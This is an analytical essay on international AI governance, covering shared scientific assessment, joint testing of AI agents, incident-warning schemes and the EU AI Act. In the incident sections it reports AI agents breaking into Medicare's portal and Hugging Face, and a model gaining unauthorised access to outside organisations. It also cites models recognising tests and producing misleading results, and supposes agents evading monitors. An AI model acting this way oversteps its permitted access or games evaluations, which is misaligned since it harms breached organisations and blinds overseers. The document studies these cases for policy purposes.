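Governments already had a similar document. At the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a review of research on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* in February 2026. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

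| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | Benefits and risks of AI outside the military | Safety of advanced AI |
| Who chose its leaders | Governments | The 40 members | The British government |
| Who settles the text | Governments approve the summary line by line | The members, by broad consensus | The chair, with advice from an international expert panel |
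| Staff support | Secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization | UN digital office, with other UN agencies | UK AI Security Institute |
| Pace | Six to seven years | Yearly, with briefs in between | Early 2025 and early 2026 |

The Safety Report shows that one willing government can produce an international assessment without delegating anything to the UN. The UN Panel can add little expertise, since both draw on the same published research. But 117 governments voted for the Panel's members, so a country that would distrust a report with a British secretariat may trust the Panel more.

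### Is scientific assessment worth pooling?

Most governments would learn from a shared assessment. The United States and China would learn less, but they could still benefit from a description of the risks accepted by scientists from both countries, which neither government could write alone.

Outsiders can check an assessment fairly easily, because it rests mostly on published work. In 2007, the IPCC wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within decades. The discovery of that error, along with a controversy over leading climate scientists' conduct, led the IPCC to change its procedures. The UN Panel's work will be harder to check until the panel explains how it weighs evidence from developers.

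States give up almost no secrecy, since the Panel has no right to demand information and cannot study military AI. They also do not need similar aims. Governments that disagree about regulation can still accept the same account of what AI agents did in an incident, although the IPCC's experience suggests they will argue about who was to blame. States can leave easily by ignoring the reports or letting the mandate lapse, neither of which harms a body that only informs. Assessment therefore passes on all five questions. Its weakness is that a government can accept a finding without acting on it.

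### What the testing network does

Governments have a looser arrangement for testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

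Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compare methods, run joint exercises and publish guidance, but the Network has no laboratory of its own. In the first exercise, members tested a model on two software platforms, and the Network reported lessons about method ahead of the scores. This was sensible because small changes in how testers run a test can have a large effect on the result.

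### A joint test of AI agents

The third and largest exercise, in 2025, tested agents. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes two strands, one led by Singapore and the other by UK AISI. It does not name the United States as a participant.

In the Singapore strand, participants tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. They gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 simulated tools in nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people then checked those judgments in their own languages. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material.

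The agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of English tests, slightly better than in other languages overall. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation, the highest pass rates reached about 99 percent, though with different models and topics. The judges were also unreliable. One disagreed with the human markers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent. In most languages they were too lenient, so an institute that relied on such a judge could easily pass an unsafe agent.

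In the UK strand, three institutes ran two openly available models through standard hacking challenges and then varied the settings. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered one model's performance but barely affected the other's. The most worrying finding for a would-be regulator was that the agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but some failures may have been due more to the faults than to the agents' limits, which would make the models look less dangerous than they are.

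The scores are weak evidence about any particular product because the participants wanted to improve testing methods and kept the models anonymous. But the joint exercise is good evidence that institutes on several continents can divide up a test and learn from doing it together.

### Who controls access to the models?

Testers in the hacking strand didn't need any company's permission because they used open models, which anyone can download and run. A closed model runs on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only on the developer's terms. Testing it before release, or without its safeguards, requires the developer's active cooperation.

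That cooperation would have to come mainly from the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes. Most other countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, expected politicisation to be a main challenge for an international scientific commission, but thought a joint safety research project might struggle to get access to models at all. Oweke told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that technology companies have called on governments to work together on AI safety but have not taken a meaningful part in the UN's discussions.

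Host governments can also cut off access to models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide for 18 days. An international body testing either one through Anthropic's servers would presumably have had to stop.

### Why methods are easier to share

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first agreed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers how to choose a test, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and record what happened. The guidance builds on a publication by the US standards institute, NIST, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A government can let foreign testers copy its methods even if it would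 never give them an American model to test.

A testing method remains just as useful when others adopt it, and using the same method makes results easier to compare. Institutes with little computing power can also contribute, as Kenya did with tasks and translations. Sharing the contents of a test is riskier. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold some details, such as questions about biological weapons or techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help attackers, and developers might end up training models on the questions, which would make the results unreliable.

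Test results are even harder to share. A bad score can damage a company, and if a certificate depended on it, the company and its government would have a strong reason to dispute the method. National institutes can avoid many of these problems by testing separately and choosing what to share with one another.

### Is model testing worth pooling?

States could gain more from shared testing than from shared assessment. A common tester could give governments information that is not in published research, and give rivals a result that neither side had produced alone. But some of the countries that least need this information control access to the models.

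Checking a tester's work is difficult. Other institutes can repeat a test on an open model, but for a closed one they need the same access as the original tester. Another difficulty is that, according to the UN Panel, leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. A common body could therefore report in good faith that a model was safe and be wrong, and governments might not find out until after release.

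Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle. Deep testing can expose an unreleased model's abilities and ways around its safeguards. The states that matter also want different things. The Network's members are mostly American allies, and even they have kept testing under national control. The United States and China would each have to worry that a shared tester was passing information to the other.

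At present, a developer or its host government can end a test by withdrawing access, so no rival could rely on a safety promise that depended on such tests. States therefore have good reason to pool testing methods now, but less reason to pool the tests themselves. A plausible next step would be for the host country's institute to run an agreed test on its own premises while a few foreign experts watched and confirmed the result. The host would keep the model, and other governments would not have to rely only on the host's word. The governments would still need to agree beforehand which models the arrangement covered, how long before release testing would start, and what would happen if the host called off a test.

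## Would states warn one another about AI incidents?

States can warn one another about an AI incident without giving outsiders access to the system, because whoever was running it when something went wrong already has most of the facts and only has to pass them on. Testing, by contrast, requires access that a developer or its government can withdraw. States are already obliged to warn one another about nuclear accidents and epidemics, and those two systems have a mixed record.

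### Why anyone would keep quiet

Most of the benefit of a warning goes to others. If a company reports that its agents have found a way around a common security control, other developers can check their own systems, and the owners of any network the agents entered can repair it. The company gets bad headlines, worried customers and perhaps new restrictions. Its government may also want to keep the incident secret, because a rival could learn from it what the country's unreleased models can do.

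A simple calculation shows what might tip the decision. Suppose that reporting an incident costs *C* in embarrassment and lost business, and brings the reporter a benefit *B*, such as help with the clean-up. Silence costs nothing if the secret holds. But with probability *p* others find out anyway, and then the reporter pays *C* plus a further penalty *F* for the cover-up. Reporting is the better choice when

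*C* − *B* < *p*(*C* + *F*).

With *C* = 10, *F* = 5 and *B* = 0, a state is better off reporting only if the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. If reporting also brings help worth 4, the threshold falls to 40 percent. The model is crude, since it leaves out conscience and domestic law, but it shows how a treaty could encourage reporting. Members can make exposure more likely, punish concealment, help whoever reports, or agree not to overreact to the news.

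### The convention that followed Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials soon suspected a Soviet source. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats had asked about it.

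Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by details such as the probable cause and the weather. The IAEA passes the information on, and each member names a contact point to receive it. Members don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but they may.

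The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to notify, and the state that had the accident judges whether it matters to other states. These gaps do less damage than one might expect because a large release of radiation is very hard to hide, so *p* in the calculation is close to one.

Detection has limits, though, because states can detect an incident and still never get an official explanation. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that comes from nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals region, where Russia reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied that there had been an accident and no other government reported one.

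The IAEA's role was also narrow at first. During the 2011 Fukushima accident, critics complained that it did little more than relay what the Japanese authorities told it. Afterwards, its members asked it to analyse the information it receives and forecast how an emergency might develop.

### Disease outbreaks and the World Health Organization

Governments gave the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, more powers. Its older rules covered only a few diseases, and countries often hid outbreaks because others punished those that reported them. Peru's cholera epidemic in 1991 cost the country an estimated $770 million in lost trade and tourism. China was slow to report SARS, a new respiratory disease that spread abroad in 2003. Governments adopted the present International Health Regulations in 2005.

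The trigger is a set of four questions that national officials ask about any worrying event:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify the WHO if at least two of the answers are yes. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS. Officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify the WHO.

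The WHO can also use unofficial sources, such as news reports and messages from doctors. It must then ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government will not cooperate and the danger is large enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other members. Its Director-General can also declare an international emergency without the country's consent. States have therefore given the WHO more authority than they gave the IAEA under the 1986 convention, where the agency mainly passes messages on.

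COVID-19 tested the regulations severely. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about cases of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and WHO headquarters picked up a report from a disease-alert service that doctors use. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and got it on 3 January, a day late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only on 11 January. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people. Two days later, the WHO's expert committee could not agree on whether to call it an emergency, and the Director-General did not declare one until 30 January.

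Unofficial sources therefore raised the alarm within hours, and the delays came afterwards, when the WHO needed details that only China could supply. According to an Associated Press investigation, WHO officials praised China in public while complaining privately that it was withholding data. They had little choice but to praise China if they wanted more data, though the praise later fed political opposition to the WHO. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 recommended giving the WHO a right to investigate outbreaks on site at short notice. Governments amended the regulations in 2024 but did not grant that right.

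Countries that reported outbreaks honestly also still risked travel and trade restrictions. The regulations limit such restrictions to what the evidence supports, but governments have often ignored this. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the European Union and the United States restricted travel from southern Africa within days, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill at detecting variants. Such treatment could discourage a health ministry from reporting the next variant.

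In both fields, outsiders were good at discovering that something had happened. But neither treaty gave them a reliable way to get an explanation or did much to protect those who volunteered one.

### The Medicare breach

An AI incident may leave no trace that outsiders can recognise. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent found a way into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public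 data.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the security flaw | 88 |
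| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for public tip-offs and called the matter a "security vulnerability". It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nevertheless said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

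A duty to notify and a contact point staffed around the clock could together have saved about five weeks out of three months. The deadlines for disease outbreaks allow 48 hours to assess an incident and 24 to report it. If they had applied from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The contact point could have saved most of the nine days that the news then took to reach the prime minister's office.

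The notification duty would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. (OpenAI may have found out somewhat before 12 August, in which case a deadline would have saved more time.) To shorten that period, developers would have to monitor their agents as they run. A deadline that starts at discovery might even reward a company for monitoring less carefully.

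What triggers the duty to report also matters. The breach would probably have been reportable under the four questions for outbreaks, adapted to AI, because it was unusual and crossed a border. If the rule had covered only serious harm, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report anything.

An agreement between states would also need a step that the Medicare case didn't have, because each member would first have to require its own companies to report to it. The United States would have the duty to warn Australia, but it could only pass on what OpenAI told it. Australia could also regulate foreign developers directly, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Wealthy countries can do this because companies want to sell there, while poorer countries have less leverage. Neither can easily compel a company that does no business on their territory.

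### The line between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, when President Xi Jinping visited President Trump in Washington, the United States and China, which build most frontier models, agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are short and nearly identical. Each announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in or by November. The White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council keeps "artificial intelligence". Officials who took the American term literally could decide that a mishap with an ordinary agent did not qualify for the channel, though the difference may be only branding.

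According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents call for an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one. The best clue to the channel's purpose comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who before the summit described an emergency hotline and named out-of-control agents among the main risks, according to *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) in the newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily).

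The previous attempt at a US-China channel on AI seems to have failed mainly because of how it was staffed. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes its end mainly to staffing. A warning line also works only if the other side is willing to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

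Even so, the incentives are better here than in most incident reporting. Suppose an American AI agent gets loose in a Chinese power company's network. A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina warns that the other side could take such a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The United States would then have a strong reason to warn China, since *B* includes avoiding retaliation. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed in 1971, for a similar reason, to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. But Beijing would still have to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, points out that the two governments have no common understanding of how to respond to an alert, so a technical fault could still look like aggression.

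A state loses the incentive to warn others when an incident's effects stay within its borders. If AI agents in a Chinese laboratory learned to evade their monitors but harmed nobody abroad, American developers would benefit from hearing about it, but China would gain nothing by telling them.

Trump and Xi held their November meeting in Shenzhen on the 19th, talking for an hour during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Nine days earlier, Bessent had raised expectations that the meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share methods for testing models and create the alert channel.

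Bessent instead announced an agreement afterwards that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and for keeping the technology under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither account includes any progress on the incident channel or a separate session of the AI dialogue. The two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December, so there is still time to settle the details this year.

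### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, a wider group made promises about reporting at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists among the signatories nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies a day after the meeting. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

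The signatories say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but none of them promises to report a particular kind of incident to anyone by a particular time. Their wording is weaker on more specific subjects. They "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system and early signs of serious harm. They also see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

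The promise about whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to offering confidential channels through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. This could prove the most useful part, because insiders can reveal AI incidents much as the alarms at Forsmark revealed Chernobyl, and a company that expects its engineers to report an incident has less to gain from hiding it.

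The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair with regard to reporting, because the declaration contains no deadline, no body to receive reports and no consequence for withholding them. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. Australia did not sign either, so the declaration would not clearly have covered the Medicare breach, even though OpenAI was a signatory. Its defenders could reply that it took a disaster to produce the nuclear convention, and that states need a shared way of classifying incidents before there can be any duty to report them.

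### Is incident warning worth pooling?

Whether states would warn one another about AI incidents depends on who receives the warning, because some arrangements require states to delegate more authority than others. With a direct line, such as the one between Washington and Beijing, two states exchange promises but delegate no authority. A centre that collected reports from many countries would hold some authority of its own, and one that could also investigate would hold a good deal more.

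| Question | Direct line between two governments | Centre that can investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a gain no state can get alone? | Yes: early word of an accident that might look like an attack | Yes: an account that does not depend on the developer or its government |
| Can members check how well it works? | Hardly, because silence may mean that nothing happened or that someone hid it | Better, if the centre publishes its findings and its evidence |
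| How much secrecy do they surrender? | Little, since the sender decides what to include | A lot, because investigators need internal logs and perhaps the model itself |
| Must they want similar things? | They need only a common wish to avoid escalation | They must agree on what counts as an incident and who may see the evidence |
| Can they override or leave? | Yes, by not calling or not answering | Yes, but they cannot take back what investigators have learned |

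The United States and China can probably sustain a direct line, even though Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen talks (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The line would help those two countries far more than it would help others such as Australia, which would have learned nothing from it in June.

A centre with some of the WHO's powers looks more useful for other countries. It could take reports from governments, companies and whistleblowers, ask the host government to confirm them within a fixed time, and warn the countries affected if it got no answer. It could do all this without entering a laboratory. States would give up some control over when bad news got out, as they have already agreed to do for epidemics.

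An international right to conduct on-site investigations is much less likely. Governments refused to give the WHO that right even after a pandemic that killed millions, and a frontier laboratory holds more commercial and military secrets than most hospitals. Aviation may offer a compromise. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives. The stated purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare breach, with American officials taking part and OpenAI supplying the logs. That would have worked only if the United States had agreed beforehand to make its companies hand over such logs.

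## Would states accept common safety standards and a shared regulator?

Incident warnings reach other governments only after something has gone wrong. Safety standards can help prevent accidents, for example by requiring developers to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But if every government writes its own standards, the rules may conflict or overlap, and developers may have to repeat the same test in slightly different formats. There is also a risk of regulatory arbitrage, because governments may weaken their rules to attract developers.

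### Clashing rules and weak rules

A common format for test reports needs little enforcement. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 points for sharing a format and 1 more for using its own. If both use country A's format, A gets 4 points and B gets 3. B would prefer that both used its format, but it would get only 1 point if it switched back alone, so it has no reason to cheat.

With arbitrage, each country does have a reason to cheat. Suppose two countries promise to enforce a strict safety rule, and each gets 3 points if both do. If one quietly relaxes the rule, it attracts developers and gets 4 points, while the other gets 1. If both relax it, each gets 2. A country gains one point by relaxing the rule whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 points although they would prefer 3. A penalty of more than one point would remove this incentive, which a promise alone does not.

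Existing standards bodies fit the first case well. The International Organization for Standardization has published more than 24,500 standards (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023) and cannot punish anyone for ignoring them. The International Electrotechnical Commission has testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat tests that another member has already done. A common format for AI test reports could spread in the same way, but a rule that made developers hold back profitable models probably could not.

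Companies sometimes apply the rules of a large, strict market everywhere, so arbitrage is not inevitable. Trager and colleagues give the example of the EU's 2016 privacy law, which Apple, Google and Microsoft followed to keep their European customers. Still, governments that wanted a strict AI rule to hold worldwide would usually need a way to penalise countries that relaxed it, as aviation and finance both have.

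### Audits of aviation authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards for air safety. Its auditors examine governments rather than airlines, checking whether each country has the necessary laws, licenses crews properly and resolves the safety problems it finds. ICAO publishes each country's level of compliance. If a national authority seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports, the auditors can declare a "significant safety concern".

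ICAO relies on its members to ground aircraft because it cannot do so itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether foreign authorities meet ICAO standards, and can keep a country's airlines out if its authority does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

Thailand felt this pressure in 2015, when ICAO auditors found serious gaps in how its authority certified airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded the country's safety rating in December. Thailand had set up a new regulator by then and went on to recertify its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the United States did not restore Thailand's rating until April 2025. Thailand made legal changes within months because its air traffic was under threat,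 but it took much longer to build a regulator that foreign governments trusted.

Poorer countries may need help as well as pressure. After a 2016 audit found a safety concern in the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and Trager and colleagues report that the country resolved the concern. Such cases are good evidence that audits can change how governments behave. They are weaker evidence of how much audits have reduced accidents, since airlines and manufacturers also have strong reasons to prevent crashes.

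### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has even less formal authority but has put more pressure on governments. The Group of Seven countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers terrorist financing. It has no treaty behind it and cannot fine anyone. Officials and experts from other countries review a government's laws, then separately judge whether the laws work in practice, against 11 defined outcomes. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a "black list". Banks and investors then become more careful about doing business in the listed countries.

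In its first listing campaign, in 2000 and 2001, the FATF examined 47 jurisdictions and listed 23. By October 2006 all 23 had changed their rules enough to come off the list.

Later research measured how listing affects capital flows. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Kida and Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They used machine learning to choose which other influences on investment to control for, and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of this very large effect may reflect weaknesses that would have put investors off anyway. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, in *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (2017), found no general effect of listing on cross-border bank flows. Governments still seem to respond to the threat of listing. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists,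 Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listing led more countries to make terrorist financing a crime.

Passing a law is easier than applying it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as consultants seeking to set up anonymous companies, which FATF standards are supposed to prevent. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that register companies for clients, across 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, including 22 percent that asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries, perhaps because the FATF had spent years threatening the havens.

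The United States shows how a powerful country can escape the pressure. In 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership but did not grey-list it. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, and in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Iran and North Korea have also changed little, despite more than a decade on the black list, because sanctions had already cut them off from most banks.

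Both precedents suggest that a government will tighten its rules if the business it would lose abroad is worth more than what it gains from lax rules at home. Thailand met that condition easily. A country with a huge domestic market or little foreign business left to lose may not.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying this model to AI through a new International AI Organization, which would certify countries, not companies or models. It would cover only civilian AI. The scheme would work in five steps:

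1. The organisation writes minimum safety standards together with national regulators.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. One option is to require licences for large models, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks whether each country's laws meet the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them.
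4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.
5. After a transition period, a country has to apply these trade restrictions itself to keep its own certificate.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a rule-breaker usually hurts the country that does it, so each government hopes another will act. Under this scheme, a government that declined to punish a rule-breaker would lose its own market access. Similarly, ships that call at ports in non-compliant countries already risk expensive inspections and delays at their next stop. But the strength of the penalty would depend on which countries applied it, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left, others could follow.

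The scheme's best feature is that countries would have to give up little secrecy. American officials would examine American developers and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, while the international auditors would mainly examine the regulators. A country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies as a service. The drawback is that an auditor who never sees a developer's models has to take much of the regulator's work on trust. *Global Shell Games* suggests that judging countries by their laws can be misleading.

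The trade penalty is less like the precedents because it would be harder to enforce. An aircraft has a known nationality and must land somewhere, so officials can easily turn it away. Nobody can tell by looking at a spreadsheet program or a car whether its designers used a model from an uncertified country. Anyone can also download an open model without going through customs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Restrictions on chips would be easier to apply, but the United States already limits chip exports to China for other reasons, and China would have little reason to earn a certificate that left those limits in place.

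Trager and colleagues support the trade link by citing research that agreements tied to trade or finance are the most likely to work. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, while most others did not. It also found that enforcement was the only design choice that might improve the others, which is encouraging for a scheme with a penalty. However, an AI safety agreement with a trade penalty would still be a safety agreement, and states may sign trade treaties more readily because they already want what those treaties require.

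Agreeing on the standards may be the hardest step. The great powers all wanted safe air travel, but Trager and colleagues expect their interests in AI to diverge. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) describe a trade-off in which an agreement can attract many countries or make strict demands, but seldom does both. Negotiations also slow as more countries join and the stakes rise. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. AI developers would release several generations of models in that time.

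### What the European Commission can do

Governments have already given one international body binding power over AI developers. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission does this through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or loss of human control.

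The rules for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that increase in severity.

| Power | What the Commission may do |
|---|---|
| Request information | Demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records |
| Evaluate a model | Test it directly or through independent experts, with access that can include source code |
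| Require measures | Order a developer to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Impose fines | Charge up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The percentage determines the maximum fine once a company's turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. A developer can avoid a long dispute by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

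Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that moves abroad can therefore escape these rules only by giving up its European customers. This gives the EU its own version of the aviation penalty without needing other countries to join in.

EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, just before enforcement began. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance harder than expected. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a machine.

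The same amendment gave the AI Office exclusive oversight of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, including law enforcement, border management, courts and some financial institutions. Governments were evidently more willing to let Brussels supervise commercial products such as chatbots than AI used by their own police.

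### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its hardest case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported.

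Both companies gave the AI Office some documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not fined anyone under these rules.

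The Commission may have no authority over the two incidents. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents occurred during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's leverage over products gives it little control over unreleased models. The certification scheme would give regulators more control over these models, at least on paper, because its licences would cover a model's development as well as its sale.

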